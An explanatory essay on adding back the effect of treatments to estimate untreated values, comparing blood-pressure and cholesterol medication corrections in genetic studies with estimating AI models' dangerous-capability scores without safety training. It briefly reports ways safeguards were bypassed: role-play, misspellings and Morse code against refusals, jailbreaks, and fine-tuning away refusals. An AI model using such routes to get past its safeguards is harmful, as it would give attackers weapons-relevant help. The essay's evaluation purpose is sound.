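# Adding back the effect of safety measures to estimate an AI model's underlying capability

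## What does it mean to add back the effect of a treatment?

Adding back a treatment effect is a statistical correction for measurements that a treatment has changed. If a drug lowers a person's blood pressure by a known amount, adding that amount to the reading gives an estimate of the pressure without the drug. Geneticists often do this because a gene that raises blood pressure is harder to find among people whose medication has lowered it. Similarly, if safety training lowers an AI model's score on tests of dangerous knowledge, researchers could estimate the reduction and add it back to the score.

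*Adjusting for Medication Use in GWAS and Its Impact on Mendelian Randomisation* (Yap, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 407,960 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. (A GWAS, or genome-wide association study, tests very many genetic variants for association with a trait.) Of these people, 93,450 took blood pressure drugs, and their median systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, was 143 mmHg. A common correction adds 10 mmHg, so a patient at that median is analysed as if the reading had been 153.

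The AI case comes from OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety report for an AI agent that researches questions on the web. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model refused to answer and scored 0%. A version with neither the extra safety training nor web access scored above 20% in every category of question.

The cuff measured the patient's blood pressure correctly, and the released model's score of zero is also correct. But the geneticist wants to know what the pressure would be without the pills, and the evaluator often wants to know what the model would score without the safety training.

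### Two possible scores, one observed

Statisticians describe this situation with *potential outcomes*. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls whatever receives a treatment a "unit" $u$, which here is a person or an AI model. Each unit has two possible responses, $Y_t(u)$ with the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ without it. "Treated" means that the drug or safety measure is present. The *untreated value* is $Y_c(u)$, what the same person or model would have scored without it. The effect of the treatment is the difference between the two responses. Nobody can observe both responses on the same unit, which Holland calls the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference."

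Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, give the example of a headache that is gone an hour after you take an aspirin. It might have gone away anyway, but you can't go back and not take the aspirin. Comparing it with last week's headache doesn't settle the question either, because Imbens and Rubin count the same person at a different time as a different unit. On that strict view, even a patient's own reading from before the prescription is only a stand-in for the untreated value, because the patient was younger then and the disease may have progressed since.

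The problem is much less serious for AI models, because a developer can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), put a safeguard on one copy and test both. Holland gives the similar example of a light switch in a room. He would be inclined to think he knew both responses just from flicking the switch, but only if he assumed that the light doesn't flicker by itself. Outsiders, however, usually get access to only one version of a model, so they can't observe the other score, just as they couldn't observe what the patient's blood pressure would be without medication.

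The phrase "without safety training" is also ambiguous. It could mean an earlier snapshot of the model or a model given the same amount of training on something else, and the two might well score differently. Imbens and Rubin point out the same problem with "she got a good job because she went to college," which is unclear until someone specifies what she would have done instead.

### The formula and its sign

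Define the *mitigation effect* as the untreated score minus the treated score of the same model on the same test. Writing it as $m(u)$,

$$m(u) = Y_c(u) - Y_t(u), \qquad \text{so} \qquad Y_c(u) = Y_t(u) + m(u).$$

The untreated value equals the observed score plus the effect, $m(u)$. This is true by definition, but it can't be used directly, because computing $m(u)$ requires the missing untreated score. It becomes a correction when the analyst replaces $m(u)$ with an estimate from another source. The *additive correction* uses the same estimate for every treated unit. In the blood pressure example, it adds 10 to the reading of anyone on medication and leaves all other readings unchanged. The corrected value for a treated unit is wrong by as much as the estimate is wrong for that unit.

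The sign causes confusion because Holland subtracts in the other order, treated minus untreated. By that convention, a drug that lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg has an effect of −10. Removing that effect from a treated reading of 143 means subtracting −10, which gives 153. "Subtracting the treatment effect" and "adding back the reduction" are therefore the same operation. If the mitigation effect is defined as positive when the mitigation lowers the score, the correction always adds the effect. If a safety-trained model scores higher than its untreated version, the effect is negative, so adding it lowers the score.

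Cholesterol is a second example, and it shows that the form of the correction matters. *Genome-wide association analysis of Framingham Heart Study data* (Rice, Sung and colleagues, 2009) corrected the LDL cholesterol of medicated people by adding 48.1 mg/dl, a figure from clinical trials. This assumes that the drug lowers cholesterol by a fixed amount. But the data were simulated, and the simulated drug removed a fixed share, 30%, in people who responded to it, so dividing their readings by 0.7 would undo the effect exactly. Both corrections go in the right direction, but they give different results. A reading of 140 becomes 188.1 with addition and 200 with division, while a reading of 100 becomes 148.1 with addition and about 143 with division.

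### What the AI scores measure

A harmful-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone do serious damage, typically with biological or chemical weapons or through cyberattacks. The long questions in the opening example cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous pathogens in national security work. Each question has a detailed rubric listing what a good answer contains. Another AI model uses the rubric to grade the answers, and OpenAI checked the model's grading against a biosecurity expert's judgement.

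Other tests use simpler scoring. One that OpenAI ran has 350 multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. Another has 108 short-answer questions based on published lab protocols, each with a serious error added. The model is given a description of the failed result and has to write the fix. In cybersecurity, the standard exercise is "capture the flag", where the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text.

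These scores all count successes. On a rubric, a refusal earns the same zero as an answer from a model with no knowledge of biology, so an evaluator can't tell from the 0% in the opening example alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The evaluator wants to know the model's *latent capability*, meaning what it could do if nothing suppressed its performance.

### Four kinds of mitigation

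A mitigation is any measure meant to reduce harmful output. Mitigations differ in where they act, which determines whether the model still has an ability that someone could uncover.

**Refusal training** changes the model's weights. A model first learns language and facts from a very large amount of text. The developer then trains it on requests and responses, often rated by people, to make highly rated responses more likely. If refusing a dangerous request gets the better rating, the model learns to refuse. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models to apply the company's safety policies, using a technique it calls deliberative alignment. The model can still have the underlying knowledge after this training. Outside testers got past some of the refusals of OpenAI's deep research model with role-play, deliberate misspellings and Morse code.

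**Output filters** leave the model's weights unchanged. A separate program, usually a classifier, reads the user's request or the model's answer and substitutes a stock reply when it detects something hazardous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable is on general release, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Some of those safeguards are looser in Mythos, which is available to vetted organisations. Any ability that Fable's filters block is still present in the weights.

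With **data filtering**, the developer removes hazardous documents from the training text before training the model, so that the model never learns from them. OpenAI lists the removal of material that could help people build weapons of mass destruction among its measures. If the filtering works, the model has no suppressed ability. Only a different model, trained on the unfiltered text, would have the ability, and perhaps nobody ever trained that model.

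**Unlearning** has a similar aim but starts from a finished model. Typically, the developer trains the model to do worse on hazardous text while also training it on ordinary text to preserve the rest of its knowledge. The untreated version is easy to identify because it is the model before this procedure. Evaluators have to test in each case whether the ability is gone or only harder to reach.

Developers combine these measures. The measures OpenAI lists against disallowed content alone are further training, a blocklist, output classifiers, output filters and monitoring for abuse. A treated score can therefore reflect several mitigations. The same complication arises in medicine, where slightly more than half of the treated people in the UK Biobank sample took more than one class of blood pressure drug.

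### The helpful-only model

To see the untreated score directly, developers make a *helpful-only model*, a version they train to comply with all requests. Names for this kind of model vary. OpenAI's system card calls the version without the added safety training "pre-mitigation" and the launched version "post-mitigation". SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, uses "railfree" in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* for a model that has its system-level filters switched off and also shows no learned refusal. The second condition matters because switching off the filters alone would leave the refusals that are in the weights.

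Such a model may not already exist. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal together, in which case no earlier version of the model has one without the other. The developer then has to build a helpful-only version specially for testing.

Even then, the result only approximates the untreated model. Anthropic took several of Mythos 5.1's biology scores from a helpful-only snapshot because refusals would have lowered them. (Mythos 5.1 itself is not a helpful-only model, despite its looser safeguards.) The snapshot came from earlier in training and still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this made no significant difference to its conclusions. OpenAI treats its pre-mitigation scores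 as a lower bound, because better *elicitation*, through better prompting, better tools or more training, might reveal more capability.

### Why evaluators want the untreated score

The simplest reason to add back the effect of safeguards is that safeguards fail, and then the score with safeguards no longer describes what an attacker can get from the model. Bowen and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. An attacker can phrase a request so that the model complies, which is known as a jailbreak. Some companies let customers train a model further on their own data, and researchers have repeatedly used that service to remove refusals. Thieves could steal the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and train the refusals away.

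The gap between the two scores can be very wide. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, on designing genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The launch candidate refused, while the railfree version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the task. An evaluator with access only to the launch candidate could have reported only that it refused. After the limited release, however, SecureBio found that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%.

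The treated score is still useful, and Bowen and colleagues want companies to publish it alongside the untreated score. Both scores matter for practical decisions. A model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals may be acceptable as an online service if its weights are well guarded, but publishing those weights would be reckless. If the untreated model has no dangerous abilities, weak refusals matter much less for now, though they are a bad sign for the developer's next, more capable model.

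Bowen and colleagues reviewed the industry's practice in early 2025 and found that companies rarely tested both the helpful-only and treated versions of a model, and that outside evaluators mostly saw the treated one. Someone who has only the treated score may be tempted to add back a published figure for how much safety training lowered some other model's score, a correction they wouldn't need if they could test the helpful-only model.

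### One model against a threshold

The comparison with genetics becomes weaker here, because the two fields use the corrected number for different purposes. If a drug lowers one patient's blood pressure by 4 mmHg and another's by 16, adding 10 to both readings leaves the first 6 too high and the second 6 too low, but their average is correct. Geneticists look for patterns across tens of thousands of treated people, so they don't need to know what any one person's untreated pressure would be. Nobody can observe the effect on a specific unit, so researchers estimate the average effect over a population instead, which Holland calls the statistical solution to his fundamental problem.

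An AI evaluation usually concerns one specific model, so errors can't average out across many models. Anthropic, for example, asks whether a model has crossed its CB-1 threshold, meaning that it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and whether the model can substitute for scarce world-class experts. OpenAI likewise has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

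Small errors in the estimated effect can also matter. The evidence on CB-1 includes two long virology tasks, on which Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. Anthropic weighs such results together with expert testing and doesn't base its decision on a single score. But if the 0.81 had come from adding an estimated effect to a treated score, overestimating the effect by 0.02 would have been enough to put the model above 0.80 when its correct score was 0.79.

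## How do genetic studies correct for medication, and how well does it work?

In a genetic association study, researchers estimate how much a trait changes with each copy of a variant a person carries. For blood pressure, the change is usually less than 1 mmHg per copy. Medication makes such small effects harder to find because doctors prescribe blood pressure drugs to people with high pressure, who tend to carry more pressure-raising variants than other people. The drugs therefore lower the readings of carriers more often than those of non-carriers, which shrinks the measured difference between the two groups.

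### Leaving treated people as measured, excluding them, or using a covariate

In a made-up example with eight people, four don't carry a certain variant and have untreated blood pressures of 120, 130, 140 and 150 mmHg. The four carriers are each 10 mmHg higher, at 130, 140, 150 and 160. Doctors treat everyone above 145 with a drug that lowers pressure by exactly 10, so one non-carrier and two carriers get it.

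| Analysis | Mean of non-carriers | Mean of carriers | Estimated effect of the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated values (unobservable in practice) | 135 | 145 | 10 |
| Treated readings left as measured | 132.5 | 140 | 7.5 |
| Treated people excluded | 130 | 135 | 5 |
| Treatment entered as a covariate | – | – | 5 |
| 10 added to treated readings | 135 | 145 | 10 |

Leaving the readings uncorrected shrinks the estimated effect by a quarter. Excluding treated people shrinks it by half, because it removes the two highest carriers but only one non-carrier. Rice and colleagues point out that the excluded people are the original upper tail of the distribution, who provide the best evidence for genetic effects. Excluding them also makes the sample smaller.

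A covariate is an extra variable that a regression holds constant. Adding one works well for age but not for medication. Majumdar (2013), in *Adjusting for Treatment Effects in Studies of Quantitative Traits*, explains that treatment status is a result of a person's underlying blood pressure, but the regression uses it as if it were a cause. The regression compares carriers with non-carriers separately among the treated and the untreated, then averages the results. In the example, the gap is 5 in both groups. The regression would also link the drug to a pressure 10 mmHg *higher*, although the drug lowers pressure by 10, because the treated people started out with much higher pressure.

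These approaches can also create associations that don't exist. Doctors prescribe statins, the usual cholesterol-lowering drugs, partly for high LDL cholesterol and partly for other risks such as obesity. An obese person with high LDL would probably have a prescription, so obese people who take no statins tend to have low LDL. Among all people who take no statins, a gene that raises weight but has no effect on LDL will therefore seem to lower LDL. Statisticians call this collider bias. Leaving medicated readings as measured has a similar result, because obese people are more likely to take statins, which lower their readings.

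*Adjusting for medication status in genome-wide association studies* (Chong, Kintu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of handling medication in a simulation of 100,000 people, 14% of whom took a drug that cut LDL by 20%. Some simulated variants affected only other risk factors and had no direct effect on LDL. The analysis still linked them to LDL every time when the researchers left the readings alone, excluded medicated people or used medication status as a covariate. When they approximately corrected the medicated readings, the false positive rate was 8%, similar to the rate with the true untreated values.

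### Evidence for adding a constant

In *Antihypertensive treatments obscure familial contributions to blood pressure variation*, Cui, Hopper and Harrap (2003) compared corrections in 767 families, in which 244 people (8.2%) took blood pressure drugs. They split the variance of systolic pressure into parts due to genes, shared environment and factors specific to each individual. The genetic part was 73.9 mmHg² with the readings as measured. It fell to 61.4 when they excluded treated people and rose to 86.6, 17% above the uncorrected figure, when they added 10 mmHg to treated people's readings.

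The standard errors are 8 to 10 mmHg², so these estimates are imprecise. But the individual-specific part hardly changed under any method, and it should have grown if the constant had mostly added noise. Cui and colleagues also tried replacing each treated reading with the 95th percentile for comparable people, which gave a genetic part of 81.9. This changed individual readings by between −53.5 and +64.5 mmHg, and lowering someone's reading further makes little sense as a correction for a drug that lowers blood pressure.

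Researchers can't tell from real data which answer is right, but in a simulation they know the untreated values. In *Adjusting for treatment effects in studies of quantitative traits*, Tobin, Sheehan and colleagues (2005) used simulated data to compare the methods then in use. Two methods did well across a range of realistic settings: adding a sensible constant, and censored normal regression, which the next part explains. A third, which did well in some settings, ranks people by how far they are from the average and replaces each treated value with an average of that value and the ones above it. Tobin and colleagues called the other three approaches (ignoring treatment, excluding treated people and using a covariate) "fundamentally flawed" and said nobody should use them. They found the same pattern when they applied the methods to real data.

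Later simulations show how large the differences can be. Choi, Dekkers and le Cessie (2023), in *A comparison of different methods for handling measurements affected by medication use*, based theirs on a Dutch study of obesity. They estimated how much systolic pressure rises with each unit of body mass index (BMI) when about 28% of people take a drug that lowers pressure by 30 mmHg on average. The statistical problem is the same for BMI as for a gene. The table below lists their slopes alongside the heritability (the share of variance due to genes) of simulated LDL in Rice and colleagues' data, at a visit where 15% of people were medicated. The last column gives the power in one of Majumdar's simulations, which is how often the analysis detected a gene that had an effect.

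| Treated readings | Slope of pressure on BMI (mmHg per unit) | Heritability of LDL | Power to detect a gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values, or the simulated drug effect reversed | 0.800 | 50.1% | 44.7% |
| Left as measured | 0.483 | 25.2% | 42.4% |
| Excluded | 0.564 | 33.5% | 31.7% |
| Covariate for treatment | 0.533 | 30.1% | 29.0% |
| Constant added | 0.800 | 47.9% | 44.3% |

Adding a constant performs best in every column. The worst of the other methods depends on the purpose. Leaving readings uncorrected gives the worst estimates of slope and heritability, but in Majumdar's simulation it loses little power because it keeps everyone in the sample.

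The perfect slope of 0.800 makes adding a constant look somewhat better than it is, since Choi and colleagues added exactly the average effect they had simulated. When they added 20 instead of 30, the slope was 0.694, so two thirds of the right constant recovered two thirds of what the drug had hidden. Adding too much did little harm in the LDL data. Rice and colleagues deliberately added 75 and then 100 mg/dl, although clinical trials suggested 48.1, and estimated heritability at 50.0% and 48.5%. With both constants, they still found the variant with the largest simulated effect, which the three flawed methods missed.

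How well the correction works also depends on whether the treated measurement is the outcome or a predictor. In all of these examples it is the outcome, which is what the researcher is trying to explain. Choi and colleagues also simulated using blood pressure to predict the thickness of an artery wall. The true slope was 0.200. Adding the correct average effect gave 0.187, while excluding treated people gave 0.200. Because the drug's effect varies from person to person, adding a constant leaves an error in each treated person's value. These errors average out in an outcome, but in a predictor they act as random measurement error and flatten the slope.

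Schmidt, Heerspink and colleagues (2019) argue in *When drug treatments bias genetic studies* that a drug biases the estimate only if the gene influences who gets the drug, or if the drug changes the gene's effect (which adding a constant can't correct). Otherwise, medication is one more environmental influence on the trait, like diet. They doubt that either condition is common enough to justify general concern. Their logic is right, and it explains why random treatment would not cause this kind of bias. For blood pressure, though, the first condition holds almost by definition, because doctors prescribe on the basis of pressure, so a variant that raises it makes a prescription more likely.

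### Censored normal regression

To add a constant, the analyst needs to know roughly how much the drug lowers blood pressure. With censored normal regression, the analyst assumes only that a treated person's blood pressure without the drug would be higher than the reading taken on it. Statisticians call the untreated value "censored" because they know a limit for it but not the value itself. The usual example is the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a study ends, which is at least the time so far.

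In *Bivariate genetic association analysis of systolic and diastolic blood pressure*, Konigorski, Yilmaz and Bull (2014) first predict untreated blood pressure from age, sex and smoking. In their model, each person has an expected pressure $\mu$, and actual untreated pressures follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around it with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Next, the analyst fits the model to everyone at once. For an untreated person, the fit uses the probability of the exact reading under the model. For a treated person with reading $y_t$, it uses the probability of a value *above* $y_t$. The fitted coefficients and $\sigma$ are the ones that make the whole data set most probable. If the gene is one of the predictors, as in the version that Tobin and colleagues recommended, its coefficient is the estimate of the gene's effect, and the analyst can stop here.

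Sometimes the analyst wants a corrected value for each treated person, for example to use in a later analysis. Konigorski and colleagues take the average of all the values that the model allows above the reading:

$$E[Y_c \mid Y_c > y_t] = \mu + \sigma^2\,\frac{f(y_t)}{1-F(y_t)}.$$

Here $Y_c$ is the untreated pressure, $f$ is the height of the person's bell curve at the reading, and $1-F$ is the area under the curve above the reading. Suppose $\mu$ is 135 and $\sigma$ is 15. A treated reading of 143 becomes about 152.5, an increase of 9.5, which is close to the usual constant of 10. A reading of 120 goes up by about 19, to 139, while a reading of 165 goes up by less than 6, to about 171. The method attributes more of the shortfall to the drug when a treated person's reading is far below the model's prediction.

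The method relies on two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the drug never raises the reading. When Choi and colleagues reduced the average drug effect from 30 to 10 mmHg and let it vary between people, 16% of treated people had higher pressure on the drug than off it, and the method did noticeably worse. The second is that knowing a person is treated tells us only that their untreated pressure exceeds the reading. This is nearly always false, since doctors choose patients for their high pressure. In the main simulation of Choi and colleagues, the resulting error was small, with a slope of 0.749 instead of 0.800. They also tried adding to the model the assumption that doctors prescribe above a certain pressure. A threshold of 140 mmHg gave 0.756, but 160 gave 0.879, so a wrong guess about prescribing can push the estimate too high.

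### Seven methods in the UK Biobank

Yap and colleagues tried seven methods on the same 407,960 people, of whom 22.9% took blood pressure drugs (6.8% of those aged 38 to 49 and 34.1% of those aged 60 to 73). Three methods adjust treated people's readings by adding 10 mmHg, adding a constant specific to each drug class, or using a form of censored normal regression. Two restrict the sample, one to untreated people and the other to those aged 38 to 49. The sixth leaves everything as measured. The seventh also leaves the readings unchanged and applies only to later causal analyses.

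The class-specific constants come from an analysis of 354 randomised trials. They are 8.5 mmHg for ACE inhibitors, 8.8 for calcium channel blockers and for thiazides, 9.2 for beta-blockers, 10.3 for angiotensin receptor blockers and 9.1 for other drugs. Yap and colleagues add up the constants for each person's drug classes, up to a maximum of four, so someone on an ACE inhibitor and a thiazide has 17.3 mmHg added to their reading. This makes sense medically because doctors add a second or third drug when the first hasn't controlled the pressure, so people on more drugs probably had higher pressure to begin with.

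| Correction | Median pressure of treated people (mmHg) | Slope of variant effects against the uncorrected analysis | Extra variants found | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 143.0 | 1 | – | 0.132 |
| Add 10 mmHg | 153.0 | 1.17 | 84 | 0.162 |
| Add class-specific constants | 158.5 | 1.28 | 149 | 0.182 |

A slope of 1.17 means the variants' estimated effects were 17% larger on average after the correction. For one variant near the gene *FGF5*, the estimate rose from 0.69 mmHg per copy without correction to 0.96 with class-specific constants. The extra variants are those that reached statistical significance only after the correction. Of the 149, 31 had never appeared in the literature. Restricting the sample tended to lose variants instead, because it left fewer people.

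Yap and colleagues also analysed treated and untreated people separately and found that variants had, on average, only 57% as much effect among the treated. Adding a constant to treated people's readings can't change that figure, because it raises them all equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The correction works because it restores the gap between treated and untreated people's readings, and carriers of pressure-raising variants are unevenly split between those groups.

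Censored normal regression yielded 67 extra variants, the fewest of the three corrections, but this isn't a fair test of the method described above. Yap and colleagues fitted their model only to untreated people and used it to predict the blood pressure of treated people, keeping the measured reading whenever the prediction was lower. The untreated group is missing most of the people with very high pressure, so the predictions are too low for the treated group. The people with the highest readings therefore got almost no correction. The top quarter of treated readings began at 155.5 mmHg before the correction and at 156.5 mmHg after it.

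More variants and a higher heritability are encouraging, but they don't prove that the corrected values are right. Adding a large number to treated readings makes the trait partly a measure of who gets treatment. Yap and colleagues note that some variants may be linked to treatment for reasons other than blood pressure, such as education or experience of discrimination in healthcare, and a correction could make those variants appear to affect blood pressure. The best check in their data is the youngest group, where too few people take the drugs for medication to distort the results much. Heritability in that group was 0.188 without any correction, close to the 0.182 that class-specific constants gave for the whole sample. Younger people may differ in other ways, so this agreement is only suggestive.

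### When the choice of method changes a causal estimate

Researchers often use GWAS results in a second analysis called Mendelian randomisation, which treats genetic variants as a natural experiment. If variants that raise blood pressure also raise the risk of heart disease, blood pressure probably causes heart disease. Yap and colleagues ran these analyses on the results from each method.

The corrections made little difference to the estimated effect of blood pressure on coronary artery disease, but they mattered more for the effect of BMI on blood pressure. Correcting with class-specific constants gave the largest estimate, 2.63 mmHg per unit of BMI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.76). Uncorrected readings gave a smaller estimate, similar to the one from untreated people only. This is probably because heavier people are more likely to get the drugs, which hide part of the increase in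 blood pressure that the researcher is trying to measure. So the correction matters most when the treated trait is the outcome and the supposed cause also affects who gets treated.

The seventh method failed. Yap and colleagues left the readings unaltered and entered medication use as a second possible cause alongside blood pressure. But the same genetic variants predict both, and the variants couldn't separate the two well enough. The standard measure of their strength was 8.6 for blood pressure and 8.3 for medication, below the usual minimum of 10. Blood pressure also appeared to affect natural hair colour, which the researchers had included as a check because no real effect should exist.

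Yap and colleagues recommend using a separate constant for each drug class where the data allow it, and otherwise trying several corrections to see whether the conclusion changes. The choice of correction matters less if a researcher only wants to know the direction of an effect.

### A fixed amount or a percentage

Rice and colleagues simulated a drug that removes a percentage of a person's LDL, and real statins probably work in a similar way. Suppose that a statin cuts LDL by 40%. A patient who starts at 5.0 mmol/L goes down to 3.0, a drop of 2.0. Another who starts at 2.5 goes down to 1.5, a drop of only 1.0. Adding 2.0 to both readings restores the first patient to 5.0 but puts the second at 3.5, which is 1.0 too high. Dividing by 0.6 recovers both values, since 3.0 / 0.6 = 5.0 and 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5. (Adding 40% to the reading is a different operation and doesn't work: 3.0 would become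 4.2.)

Adding a compromise constant of 1.5 gives 4.5 and 3.0. The patients' average is now correct, at 3.75, but the difference between them is 1.5 when it should be 2.5. A percentage cut shrinks the differences among treated people, and adding the same constant to everyone can't restore them.

The choice between adding a constant and adding a percentage matters less for blood pressure, because readings vary less in proportion to their size. The middle half of treated readings in the UK Biobank lie between 131.5 and 155.5 mmHg. Reversing a 10% cut would add 14.6 mmHg at the bottom of that range and 17.3 at the top, so adding a constant 16 would give a result within 1.5 mmHg of the percentage correction across the range.

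### Fitting the correction from the data

Chong and colleagues developed GEMRA, a method for choosing both the size and the form of the correction without relying on trials. They test many corrections, some fixed amounts and some percentages. For each one, they correct the medicated readings, run a complete GWAS and add up the share of the trait's variance that the significant variants explain. They keep the correction with the highest total. The idea is that a wrong correction leaves medicated people's readings too high or too low for reasons that have little to do with their genes, so genes explain less of the variation.

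They tested GEMRA on 1,000 simulated data sets in which the drug cut LDL by 20%. It correctly chose a percentage correction in 84% of them. In the other 16% it chose a fixed amount, but the estimated gene effects were still more accurate than with no correction. Variation in how well the drug worked for different people made the estimates less precise but didn't bias them much.

Chong and colleagues then applied GEMRA to four ancestry groups in the UK Biobank and to a study in rural Uganda. For statins, the best percentage was 30% or 40% in every population, reasonably close to the average reduction of 28% found in one meta-analysis of clinical trials. The best fixed amount varied more, from 0.3 mmol/L for Ugandans to 1.2 for African participants and 1.6 to 1.8 for European, East Asian and South Asian participants.

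Statins probably lowered LDL by a smaller amount in Uganda because the Ugandans had less LDL to lose. Their median age was 30, against 58 for the Europeans, and their median LDL was 2.0 mmol/L, against 3.5, so the same percentage reduction would be a smaller amount. Someone who had tried only fixed amounts might have concluded that statins barely work in Uganda. A constant that fits the population it came from can be badly wrong in another with a different starting level.

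However, the Ugandan figures are weak evidence for the exact size of the effect. Only 24 of about 6,170 Ugandan participants took statins, and changing 24 readings can hardly affect how much variance the genes explain. The African group, with 573 statin users, is more informative, and its gap, from 1.2 to 1.6, is much smaller.

For systolic blood pressure, the best percentage correction was 10% in all populations. The best fixed correction was 5 or 10 mmHg everywhere except Uganda, where it was 25. But genes explained 9.6% of the variance there with 25 mmHg and about 9.4% with 10 or 15, so there is little evidence for preferring 25. The percentages also look coarse, since all the reported ones are multiples of ten. Reversing a 10% cut adds about 16 mmHg to a typical treated reading, which seems inconsistent with a best fixed correction of 5 or 10 mmHg in the same people.

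How researchers identify who takes medication may also matter. Chong and colleagues recorded blood pressure drugs for about 10% of their European participants in the UK Biobank, less than half the share Yap and colleagues found in their own UK Biobank sample. If some treated people were counted as untreated, their readings would not have been corrected.

Choosing the correction that makes genetic effects look strongest and then reporting those effects also risks being circular. Chong and colleagues found no sign of this in their checks, but they suggest fitting the correction on one part of the sample and applying it to another.

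### What success means

Chong and colleagues say that no existing approach reliably restores the unmedicated value. Geneticists say a correction works when it gives better estimates of the association between genes and the trait. They judge this from simulations, where they know the truth, and from indirect signs in real data, such as finding additional variants.

Balakrishnan, Beaty and colleagues (2017) came closer to checking the readings themselves in *Methods to estimate underlying blood pressure*. They selected people with untreated high blood pressure from a long-running American heart study (1,078 of them at the second visit), so the untreated pressure was on record. They matched each person to a treated person of similar age, sex, race and BMI, and used the treated person's reading as an estimate of what the untreated person's would have been on medication. Then they corrected that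 reading for medication and compared the result with the untreated person's recorded pressure.

Adding 10 mmHg left systolic pressure about 4 to 5 mmHg too low on average, while class-specific constants came within 2 mmHg at every visit. These constants were 15.5 mmHg for a diuretic alone and 17.1 for a diuretic with a beta-blocker, whereas Yap and colleagues would add 8.8 for a thiazide diuretic alone and 18.0 for the pair. For diastolic pressure, the lower number in a reading, adding 5 mmHg came within 2 mmHg of the true value on average, while the class-specific constants overshot it by 7 to 9 mmHg.

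Errors for individuals were large with every method. The range containing 95% of them was 35 to 52 mmHg wide, so a corrected reading could easily be 20 mmHg off. Part of that spread comes from the matching, since the "treated" reading belonged to a different person. Yet the class-specific corrections gave the correct rise in systolic pressure with age, 0.90 mmHg per year, while dropping the treated readings gave 0.65.

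## What must be true for a constant correction to recover the untreated value?

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that corrected readings could differ from a person's true blood pressure by 20 mmHg and still correctly estimate how much pressure rises with age. A little algebra shows how this is possible and what a correction needs to work.

### The error for one unit and for an average

Let $d$ be the constant that the analyst adds to treated readings. The treatment's true effect on unit $u$ is $m(u)$, so the treated reading is $Y_c(u) - m(u)$, and the error in the corrected value is

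$$\big(Y_t(u) + d\big) - Y_c(u) = d - m(u).$$

The correction is exact for a patient only if the drug's effect on that patient is exactly $d$.

A constant correction can recover a group's average more accurately than individual values. Across many treated people, the errors average out to $d - \bar m$, where $\bar m$ is the average treatment effect. Suppose effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg and $d$ equals $\bar m$. The typical error is then 8 mmHg for one person but 0.08 mmHg for the mean of 10,000 treated people, because random errors in a mean shrink with the square root of the number of people.

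### The error in an association

Geneticists mostly want a slope, such as the change in pressure with each copy of a variant. Let $T$ be 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else. The corrected data then contain $Y_c + T(d - m)$ for each person, and regressing them on a predictor $G$ gives

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y_c, G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(T(d-m),\, G\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}.$$

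The first term is the slope that the untreated values would give. The second is the bias, which is zero if the errors are unrelated to $G$, even if they are large. Large errors still make the estimate less precise.

When $G$ only separates carriers of a variant from non-carriers, the bias is easier to read:

$$\text{bias} = p_1(d - \bar m_1) - p_0(d - \bar m_0),$$

where $p_1$ is the share of carriers who take the drug, $\bar m_1$ is its average effect on those carriers, and $p_0$ and $\bar m_0$ are the same for non-carriers. In the earlier example with eight people, the drug lowered pressure by 10 in half of the carriers and a quarter of the non-carriers. With no correction, $d$ is 0 and the bias is $0.5(-10) - 0.25(-10) = -2.5$, which is why the estimated effect of the variant was 7.5 when it should have been 10.

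If the drug works equally well on average in both groups, the bias reduces to $(p_1 - p_0)(d - \bar m)$. Suppose that 24% of carriers and 23% of non-carriers take the drug, and that the constant is 5 mmHg too high. Treated people's corrected values are then 5 mmHg too high on average, but the slope is off by only 0.05 mmHg. This helps explain why Rice and colleagues could add far too much to LDL readings with so little loss.

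### Six conditions

For the constant to recover the untreated value of each unit, the following have to hold:

1. The untreated version is well defined, and the estimate of the effect comes from a comparison with that version.
2. The analyst knows which units were treated, with what and how much.
3. The treatment has the same effect on every unit, on the scale on which the analyst adds the constant.
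4. The estimate comes from a source free of confounding, meaning that the treated and untreated units in it didn't already differ.
5. The effect carries over from the units in that source to the units being corrected.
6. No floor has squeezed different untreated values into the same treated reading.

Estimating an association between the untreated value and a predictor requires weaker assumptions than recovering each unit's untreated value. The effect can vary from unit to unit, as long as the variation is unrelated to the predictor and the constant correction $d$ is close to the average effect among the treated.

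### Defining the treatment and its absence

Cox and Reid (2000) point out in *The Theory of the Design of Experiments* that a new drug can be compared with no treatment, a placebo (an inactive pill that looks the same) or the best existing therapy. Each comparison gives a different effect. If a new drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg more than a placebo but only 2 mmHg more than the best existing drug, adding back 2 mmHg would estimate the patient's blood pressure on the existing drug.

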